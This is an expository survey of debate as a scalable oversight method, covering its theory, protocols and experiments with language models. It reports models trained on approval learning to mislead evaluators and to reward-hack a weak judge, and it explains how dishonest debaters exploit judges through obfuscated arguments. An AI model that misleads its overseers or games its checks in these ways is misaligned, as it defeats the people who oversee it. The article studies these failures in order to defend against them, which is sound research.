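# Debate as a scalable oversight method: self-play debates and checking large volumes of AI output in parallel

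## Weak judges, strong systems and the debate game

Debate is a scalable oversight method, a way for a weaker supervisor to judge or train an AI system that is better at the task. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI, when language models could not yet hold an argument. Researchers have since run debates with large language models as both the debaters and the judge.

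### When the supervisor cannot check the answer

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely through feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as better answers get higher ratings, and Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how far one can expect that. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture, and the model can simply copy them. They cannot do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In a third kind of task, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to find even with the answer in front of them, so a rating only records whether the answer looked right.

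In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF and gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, on questions about a reading passage and on programming problems. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Training rewarded approval, and the models got better at earning it, though nobody had set out to make them misleading. The evaluators would presumably have caught more errors with more time, but a supervisor with a long queue has little time for each answer.

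Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They are writing about AI-written safety research, where success has no clear definition and people make systematic errors of judgement, but the same problem arises wherever approval is used as a proxy for correctness.

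A supervisor can also fail because there are too many answers to check, even if each one is easy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code overstate productivity, as Anthropic admits, but a person or an AI system still has to read the code. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers who must check large quantities quickly will catch even fewer mistakes.

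An obvious remedy is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model does the rating. For example, one model summarises a contract, a second model reads the contract and scores the summary, and the score becomes the first model's reward. The second model doesn't tire and costs little to run. But it makes errors, and training the first model on its scores leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting errors in how its work is scored instead of doing the work well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* when they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The reward kept rising while the share of correct final answers fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

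*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes roughly this tradeoff between human and machine feedback. Human labels are expensive, and developers usually collect them before training, so they describe an older version of the model than the one being trained. Developers can generate machine labels during training, but these become unreliable under adversarial pressure.

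### The 2018 proposal

Debate leaves the judge as weak as before and changes what the judge gets to see. In the simplest version, the game goes like this:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing".
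5. The game is zero-sum. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

An episode is one debate, from opening statement to verdict. In self-play training, copies of a single model argue both sides and learn from winning or losing. Programs have used self-play to reach superhuman strength at Go. As one copy improves, the other faces a harder opponent, so the difficulty rises without anyone designing harder exercises. Self-play also keeps the two sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

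The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater's best policy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, and training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. An analogy with complexity theory suggests that a judge could then settle questions far harder than any it could check alone. Irving and colleagues said that the claim is empirical and might hold in some settings but not in others.

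"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska". The traveller, who is the judge, can't tell whether a better destination exists. The other debater, Bob, answers "Bali", which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a problem the traveller had not thought of. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed from every possible destination to the processing time for a passport, which the traveller can look up.

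The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge's opinion swings at each step. The traveller would have felt sure about Bali after two statements and about Alaska after three.

The debaters also leave much unsaid, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers. If Alice had answered the Bali suggestion by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, since the switch concedes that Bali beats Alaska. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. That path can represent the tree only because a capable opponent picked the strongest continuation available at each fork. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an expert's opening move was good but can watch two strong players finish the game and count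 the score.

The comparison also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the debaters. If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, he would have lost despite having the better answer, and the traveller could not have learned this from the transcript. The example also favours debate because a single fact can settle it. Many real questions require weighing many pieces of uncertain, partly overlapping evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate, in its current form, has a good way to combine them.

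### The image experiment

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, called the language models of the day insufficient for testing debate in words. The first experiment therefore used pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Since no available system could reason better than its judge, the experimenters gave the debaters more information instead, letting them see the whole image while the judge, a small neural network, saw only a few pixels.

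The experimenters first trained the judge to recognise digits from six (or, in a second version, four) non-black pixels chosen at random. In the game, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until they reached the limit, and the judge picked whichever of the two claimed digits better fitted the visible pixels. In a variant, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

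| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar uncommitted | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The comparison with random pixels is reasonably fair, even though the judge in the last column chooses between two digits instead of ten. The experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any one of them succeeded. The true digit therefore had to beat all nine alternatives, just as it does when the judge guesses from random pixels. OpenAI's explanation for the gain is that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a given lie.

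The gap between the last two columns is arguably the more useful result for anyone designing a debate. Forcing the liar to commit to a story added about 25 points with four pixels and about 14 with six, because a lie that can change in response to each objection is much harder to refute.

The experiment is thin evidence about debate in general, partly because a revealed pixel is always genuine, unlike a sentence, which can be false. The players also used a search procedure instead of being trained to debate. It tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, which approximates perfect play. Even then, the liar won 11.1% of the six-pixel games, mostly by passing other digits off as 8s or 9s, so the judge had particular weak spots that a strong player found. The team also played an informal version in which people argued in words over whether a hidden photograph showed a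 cat or a dog and could reveal one pixel. The honest player tended to win, but nobody ran it as a formal study.

### Two things that resemble debate

Experimenters need a version of the game without an opponent to test whether the opponent makes a difference. They usually use consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer to the judge. In the holiday example, the traveller would hear only Alice's case for Alaska. In some versions the judge can ask questions, but no other party has a reason to bring up Bali. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy to simulate the signal from RLHF, where the supervisor also faces one system making its best case.

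Many experimenters assign the consultant its answer, so in some sessions the judge hears only an argument for a false answer. Debate can then look good partly because this baseline is so poor. Elasky and colleagues prefer what they call open consultancy, where the AI produces its own answer and defends it. There is still no critic, but the AI is not made to argue for a false answer.

The other related method, multi-agent discussion, causes more confusion because its literature usually calls it "multi-agent debate". Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then typically take a majority vote. There is no judge, and no model gains anything by showing that another is wrong.

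*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion among groups of five small language models with a vote on the models' first answers, using seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single model averaged 72.1%, the best form of discussion 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. Most of the vote's lead over discussion with this model comes from one arithmetic test, and the two methods are about level on the other six benchmarks, so the discussion rounds added little. The paper also gives a mathematical explanation. If each model shifts its belief according to how many peers gave each answer, its expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round.

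Judged debate is meant to break that symmetry by rewarding one side for finding the other's mistake. The disappointing results for discussion are therefore weak evidence against judged debate, as successes would be weak evidence for it.

### Training signal or check

People use judged debate for two purposes. The 2018 proposal uses it for training. The judge's verdict serves as a reward, and the model learns from many debates. Irving and colleagues note that, after training, one can stop once the model has stated its answer, so a user might never see a debate.

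The alternative is to run a debate on each finished answer. One system, the critic, examines or attacks an answer given by another, the proposer, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. Elasky and colleagues study this form of debate on programming and logic problems, without training the debaters. They aim to produce better labels for training, which may partly explain why people confuse the two uses, since the same verdict can reward a model or decide whether an answer is released.

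Both uses produce many debates. For example, a training run with 500 debates per update and 100 updates would produce 50,000. In training, though, the developer chooses the number of debates, and nobody relies on any single verdict. The judge's random mistakes partly cancel out. Its systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the debaters keep learning and will find them. Winning by exploiting these mistakes instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

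Using debate to check AI output requires at least one debate per answer, so a batch of 100,000 answers needs at least 100,000 debates. If the judge accepts a faulty answer, that answer goes straight to whoever uses it. Debaters that are no longer learning are less likely to exploit the judge's blind spots, unless earlier training has already taught them where those are. In 2018, OpenAI listed the extra computation that debate requires among its drawbacks. When debate is used for training, most of that computation happens during the training run, but checking requires it again for every answer.

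The size of the batch also largely determines who can judge. A person who needed five minutes per debate would take more than 8,000 hours to judge them all, about four years of full-time work. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short even in training, and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts. They reasoned that this model could be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The model would judge most debates, and people would judge some of the same ones to measure how often it agrees with them.

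## Why the honest side should win, and when it may not

### One adviser or two opponents

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie has a precise counterpart in complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computation and asked which questions this judge could decide with the debaters' help.

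Suppose the question is whether some of the numbers in a list of 100 add up to exactly one million. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to try. A single adviser who knows a combination that works can give it to the judge to add up. Problems like this, where a "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check, make up the class NP. The judge doesn't need to trust the adviser, because a false proof fails the check. But an adviser who says that no combination works usually has no short proof to offer.

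Adding an opponent lets the judge settle this case too. Alice says that no combination works, and Bob wins if he produces one that does. If Bob is good enough to find any working combination that exists, his failure to produce one proves Alice right. The same idea extends to longer debates, where Alice makes a statement, Bob picks the reply that hurts her case most, she picks her best answer, and so on. Under optimal play, Alice wins exactly when she has an opening statement that lets her win whatever Bob does.

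| What the judge hears | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | The judge's own check succeeds | P |
| One statement from Alice | Some statement passes the check | NP |
| A statement and a reply | Some statement passes whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that grows with the question | Alice has a winning strategy | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is an example. Say Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her two figures add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 splits a single number remains. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that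 last number is prime. A debate about how many numbers of up to 300 digits are prime would take about a thousand splits, although no computer could check those numbers one by one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge doesn't need to read the whole exchange, because a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough.

Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only" and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. The results still suggest that a weak judge need not limit what debate can teach if the debaters are strong enough.

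The second debater makes up for the lack of an exact definition of human judgement. When the judge has an exact definition of the computation, one adviser can do as well as two. The 1992 result IP = PSPACE shows that such a judge can reach the same class of problems as debate by putting random questions to a single untrusted adviser. Human judgement, however, can only be queried as a black box, by asking a person and getting an answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the single-adviser result does not carry over to this setting, whereas the debate result does.

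### Cross-examining a long calculation

The halving game takes many turns, and people who argue in words can be evasive at each one. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019 on physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Debaters had 250 characters for each argument. The dishonest debater could make a vague claim early and later say it had meant whatever was convenient.

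Their remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a claim. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate has since moved to, and copies cannot talk to one another. A dishonest debater must therefore either work out a full story in advance, which gives the honest one something definite to attack, or risk contradicting itself. People can only imitate this, for instance by playing in teams of two, but it is easy with a language model because one can remove the later messages and ask again.

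*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) turns this into a very short protocol. For example, Alice might go through a company's 10,000 expense claims and report the total that the rules allow. She writes out the whole calculation, with a ruling on every claim and a running total. Bob reads it and challenges one line, number 6,212, where Alice added a $275 claim to a total of $803,450 and wrote $803,825. The judge does that one addition, gets $803,725, and Alice loses. If the line had been correct, Bob would have lost.

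Bob could also have disputed a ruling, for example on whether a client dinner qualifies. The judge would then have read one receipt and the rule on dinners. In either case, the judge can skip the other 9,999 lines because Bob could have picked any line and had a strong incentive to pick a wrong one.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class whose proofs can be exponentially long. No debater could write out such a proof, but the judge can ask separate copies of Alice for single lines. Since the copies cannot confer, their answers will eventually contradict each other unless they all come from one consistent proof.

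### What the argument assumes

This argument rests on three assumptions. One is that the debaters play optimally, or close to it. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half Alice got wrong, which generally means counting the primes himself. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable models with a real incentive to oppose each other, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic.

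The judge must also be right about small claims. A debate narrows a large dispute to one check, so a single error in that check reverses the result, and both human and machine judges make such errors.

The third assumption is that the honest debater can find any flaw in an argument. It is easy to overlook because a debater with unlimited computing power could always do this. Real debaters have limited computing power, and the first problem with the theory came from that limit.

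### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither the debaters nor the judge can find the flaw, even though both debaters know the argument is wrong.

Their simplest case concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes, which nobody has published. A fast test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters can be certain that factors exist. The dishonest debater, Alice, says that there are none. She picks some number X and makes two claims:

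1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Bob knows that at least one claim is false. To find out which, he would have to make progress on factoring RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. So he guesses, Alice splits the range again, and he guesses again. Reaching a single candidate takes about a thousand splits, and the chance that random guesses lead to a true factor is around one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The debate almost certainly ends at a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048. The judge checks it, finds Alice's last claim correct and declares her the winner.

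Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would fool anyone for long, because Bob could explain that factoring is notoriously hard and that his failure to point to a factor therefore means little. The physics debates worried them more, because they managed to build such arguments for all the questions they had been studying, and the arguments looked just like honest ones. Roughly, the dishonest debater starts from the false answer and finds a related subclaim that would support it, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts it and repeats the process. If ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, so the debater has almost certainly asserted a false premise without knowing which one it is.

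Distrusting long arguments in general would not help, because honest arguments are long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments as trees, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of the tree drawn. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the final small claims. Whether a complicated argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater who thinks it is probably sound and another who thinks it probably has an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is dishonest.

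They concluded that the original hope had been too optimistic. If the debaters have limited computing power, debate can essentially only establish what they could verify by going through the entire argument. In complexity terms, this reduces what debate can establish from NEXP to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins. They allowed that one can still trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to hit a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws. The later protocols can be read as attempts to use these exceptions.

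### Writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol from the expense example, gets its name because both the judge and the honest debater can work efficiently. If solving the problem takes T steps, winning honestly takes on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because Alice has to write down every step, so Bob can read through them until he reaches the wrong one.

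Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol from clear-cut steps such as addition to human judgements on which people disagree. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. At each step that calls for judgement, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. She might say there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in a given study. The debaters then use a shared random number to settle the answer as yes or no, and continue. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a sample of people about that one study. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure.

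This version needs a stability condition, because small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long calculation. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final outcome may shift by at most K times that amount, where K is a fixed number. The percentage of people who answer yes to a survey question easily meets this condition, but whether the number of yeses is odd or even does not, since one changed answer reverses it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that such a fragile result would hardly mean anything even if it could be computed.

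When the condition holds, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repetition can bring that probability arbitrarily close to 1. The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the calculation. Even with K equal to 1, though, the constants in the published protocol imply roughly 20 million human answers about the disputed step. Those constants are presumably very loose, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of judgements grows than for estimating how many would be needed.

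The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice must write out a complete argument that a person could in principle check from start to end. For a large code change, the documentation would have to answer in advance every criticism a reviewer might raise. An expert model may also give correct answers for which no written argument of feasible length exists. Doubly-efficient debate thus loses the main attraction of the prime-counting game, in which Alice expands only the small part of the argument that Bob disputes.

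### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to get this back. In their protocol Bob no longer has to point to the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, and it is Alice who has to find fault with his numbers. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and a debate runs as follows:

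1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the main claim than he gave before, and Alice called the direction, she scores in proportion to the gap. If she called it wrongly, she loses points.
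5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the last level, human judgement settles the remaining small claim, and Alice scores according to how far Bob's probability was from it.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 20 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob answers that one of the 20 is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His answer implies that the main claim is certainly false, as he said all along, and that each subclaim is 95% likely to be true. Alice can then pick any subclaim. It will most likely be true, so Bob's 95% will be off by five percentage points, and her score will be correspondingly tiny. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about a quarter of a percentage point, so Bob still comes out ahead without finding the false subclaim.

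But a dishonest Bob can do the same to a valid argument. If all 20 subclaims are true and Alice needs every one of them, he can still say that one is false and that he can't tell which. Alice knows he is wrong but can't show that any one of his numbers is off by more than five points. The rules don't distinguish this case from one where the argument is flawed, and Alice loses in both.

They work only for arguments in which no conclusion depends on so thin a margin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability of ρ × ε of changing. The chain of 20 necessary steps has ρ = 20. Suppose instead that two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. To overturn it, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those in favour,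 so ρ is 4. If Bob denies the claim, he has to cut his confidence in the supporting studies from 100% to 75% on average, and Alice can point to that error of 25 points.

An honest Alice who can find one stable way to split the question, and can answer all the subclaims, has a positive expected score against any opponent. For every strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who keeps her average score close to what her correct answers earn her, even if her arguments are obfuscated and unstable. Without stability, the protocol therefore rejects good arguments, which makes it less useful but no less safe, since it still doesn't let bad ones through.

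Bob's extra computation is modest as long as Alice splits claims into few parts. The bound on it contains a factor of 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 10¹⁸ for 20, so the 20-part argument above illustrates the logic but not the modest computation.

The protocol's safety guarantee is also an average over many questions, which is enough to give a model the right incentives in training but offers little assurance that a particular answer is correct. The right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's. The result holds in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits first and the other responds, and training has to reach that equilibrium. Three additional authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by its definition of stability.

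Mathematical proofs don't meet the stability condition, because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs in the language Lean for the mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. That seems increasingly practical, as AI systems now produce long Lean proofs, but many arguments outside mathematics also fail if a single step is wrong.

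### Sampling for errors

In October 2026, three of the same authors and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The new protocol doesn't use probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. A human judge decides the claim reached in the last round.

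Suppose Alice has written a quantitative social science paper and defends one of its statistical assumptions by claiming that two thirds of the published papers on the subject support it. The agreed rule is that a majority is enough. If there is no majority, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting the assumption. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she counted, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support it. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single wrongly counted paper could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The sensitivity rule is meant to exclude claims like this.

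Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of query complexity. They show that it is equivalent to stability, so the protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, and the majority example again has ρ = 4. Bob computes it from Alice's answers and the rule that combines the subclaims by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The solution also gives the probability with which he should draw each subclaim. If he uses these probabilities, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ whenever the claim above it is false.

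Over d levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, which is 1 in 64 for ρ = 4 and three levels. One debate is therefore a poor check, but repeated debates can catch a false answer reliably, because an honest Alice never loses and so a single loss exposes a lie. About 293 debates give a 99% chance of catching a false answer. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at all three levels would take almost a million checks.

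These calculations assume that the judge is always right. A judge with an independent 1% chance of error on each final claim would reject a sound answer in about 95% of such series.

The protocol also deals with the factoring trick. Alice can claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of a hundred ranges, but her conclusion depends on every one of these claims, so Bob can show that the argument is too sensitive. If she instead halved the range at each level, the sensitivity would stay low, but she would need a thousand levels, and the rules fix the depth in advance.

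The guarantee applies to each question, not just to the average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. This is a clear advance over prover-estimator debate for checking finished answers, and Li and colleagues also expect it to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better in general. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every one of its d levels and human judgement is a black box, Bob and the judge together must query it on the order of ρᵈ times. This count includes the judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so the limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, which saves the judge work but makes Bob read everything. The limit is fairly firm for debate as theorists have studied it so far. Doing better would require assuming something about how human judgement works, or finding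 a way to use Bob's knowledge of the subject.

The protocol uses little of that knowledge. Bob needs to understand the argument's structure well enough to measure its sensitivity, and then he picks subclaims to check at random, without having to know whether any of them is true. The original proposal relied on a strong opponent who could see the flaw, but the best provable guarantee now comes from an opponent who does little more than run a spot check.

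Chen and colleagues show that the second debater is sometimes unnecessary. If the result of a computation stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change, a judge can verify it with a single untrusted adviser. The number of human judgements needed is roughly proportional to one divided by that fraction, so a result that tolerates 5% wrong answers needs a small multiple of 20 judgements. The researchers think many tasks could be made this robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Their method requires an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build the argument as the debate proceeds. It also cannot cover computations whose result depends on every answer, because a judge with only one adviser would have to check them all. If people would all answer alike, a few human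 judgements are still enough for these computations in doubly-efficient debate, because an opponent can point to the wrong answer.

### An attempt to train the protocol

These theorems describe how ideal players would behave. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether language models learn to behave this way. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as the prover and one as the estimator, on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct, and larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge at the end.

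Training updated the estimator after every batch of debates to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the larger models' verdicts, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. If it had worked, the estimator's probabilities should have become more accurate, and the prover should have learned to find the remaining errors.

Neither happened in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. The prover's behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%, even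 though it was given the passage.

Guan and Hou find that each of the theory's assumptions failed. The estimator was not calibrated, the arguments were not stable, the prover did not respond to its incentives, and the verdicts at the bottom were too noisy to reward correct play. They attribute these failures to a structural mismatch between what the game rewards and what models can learn through gradient-based training, rather than to the size of the models.

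The experiment doesn't really support such a strong conclusion. The models were tiny by 2026 standards and the debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou say both probably contributed to the result. They also write that the models settled on degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but this is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. It looks more as if training never got started. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say the results do not refute the framework.

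The failure still helps show in what order to build such a system. If the prover can't split a claim into relevant parts, the estimator has nothing sensible to estimate, and both then learn noise from the noisy verdicts. Guan and Hou recommend making the verdicts reliable first, then collecting coherent arguments without any training, then calibrating the estimator on those arguments, and finally letting the prover and estimator compete.

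### Learning what the judge accepts

A more basic criticism is that the theory has focused on the wrong difficulty. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues note that earlier work mostly treats the debaters as players who already know how the judge will rule and only have to compute the best move. But debate is a training method, and a model in training has to learn what the judge accepts, so it may never discover a winning honest strategy even if one exists.

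Lechner and colleagues also doubt that computing power will be AI systems' main advantage over people. Even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such instances, it has probably learned something about the ones that occur in nature. They conclude that learning should be at the centre of the theory. The physics debates also suggest this, since Barnes and Christiano found that experts often know things through concepts and experience that they can't turn into an argument for a layperson.

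In their model, questions arrive one at a time. One debater proposes an answer, the two debate it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer, and they know only that the judge belongs to a class of possible judges. The measure of success is how few wrong answers they propose.

Debate can fail even when the judge never errs. Suppose the same yes-or-no question keeps coming up and the proposer can use one of two arguments. One is conclusive and leads the judge to the correct verdict. The other proves nothing, and the judge accepts whatever the opponent replies. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument, and the opponent agrees, the proposer wins. It then has no reason to change and stays wrong forever. This happens in a quarter of cases, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. If the opponent always objects,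 the proposer finds the right answer after an average of 1.5 losses.

Training may not produce an opponent that objects. One that minimises its worst-case number of losses has no incentive to, because against a perfect proposer it loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose scoring opponents by regret, which counts only the losses they could have avoided. This fixes the example, but not every case. In another, two opposed debaters can both have the lowest possible worst-case regret and still get half of the answers wrong, while two debaters that cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. These examples are artificial and don't establish how often real training would go this way, but they show that competition between the debaters isn't always the fastest way to learn.

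Lechner and colleagues' results on wrong verdicts are more worrying for practice. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can't avoid when the judge is always right. They show that for some classes of judges, k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, even if the debaters cooperate. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k false ones, the number of mistakes is k plus terms that matter less over time, so the error rate settles at the rate of false feedback. In debate it may stay several times higher. This can happen even without an adversary timing the wrong verdicts. In one example, cooperating debaters with a faultless judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue, but when wrong verdicts are placed at random, they make at least one and a half mistakes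 for each wrong verdict.

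## Setting the rules of a debate and testing whether it helps the judge

Debate protocols with proven guarantees prescribe how a debater splits a claim and which part the debate examines next. Most experiments with capable language models instead use free-form debate, in which the debaters argue in ordinary prose and can raise any point they like. Free-form debate is easy to set up, but the guarantees don't cover it, so its designers have to choose the rules and then measure whether the judge's verdicts improve. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study how far this form can go in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

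### Who argues for what

Experimenters have usually assigned one debater to argue for the right answer to a question and the other to argue for a wrong one, regardless of which answer each model would have given on its own. The two then always disagree, and a judge who guesses is right half the time, which makes the results easy to interpret. Assigning sides also covers the case that worries people most, in which a capable system argues for something false.

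When debate is used to check real answers, the proposer instead defends whatever answer it has arrived at. Models told to argue for a falsehood may also do it badly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that RLHF had trained all their debaters to be honest, among other things, which may have handicapped the one arguing for the false answer. If so, their results make debate look somewhat better than it is.

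They also studied open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would choose and the opponent has to argue for the other. This is closer to real use, but the opponent has to defend a wrong answer whenever the first debater chooses correctly, which happened 84% of the time on text questions without a source article.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, let the critic agree with the proposer, so the judge hears an objection only when the critic believes there is something to object to. In training, though, the debaters could learn to always agree because it is easier than arguing. The paper sketches a scoring rule to discourage this. If the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if the answer is wrong.

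The rules also set whether the debaters defend two rival answers or argue about a single proposal. Rival answers suit multiple-choice tests, where the judge knows that one of two options is right and can find it by ruling out the other. Real work seldom comes with a second answer, and if it did, both could be wrong. Elasky and colleagues tried having both debaters propose solutions but stopped because debaters scored only on their own answers had no reason to engage with each other. A proposer and a critic are the natural choice for checking finished answers.

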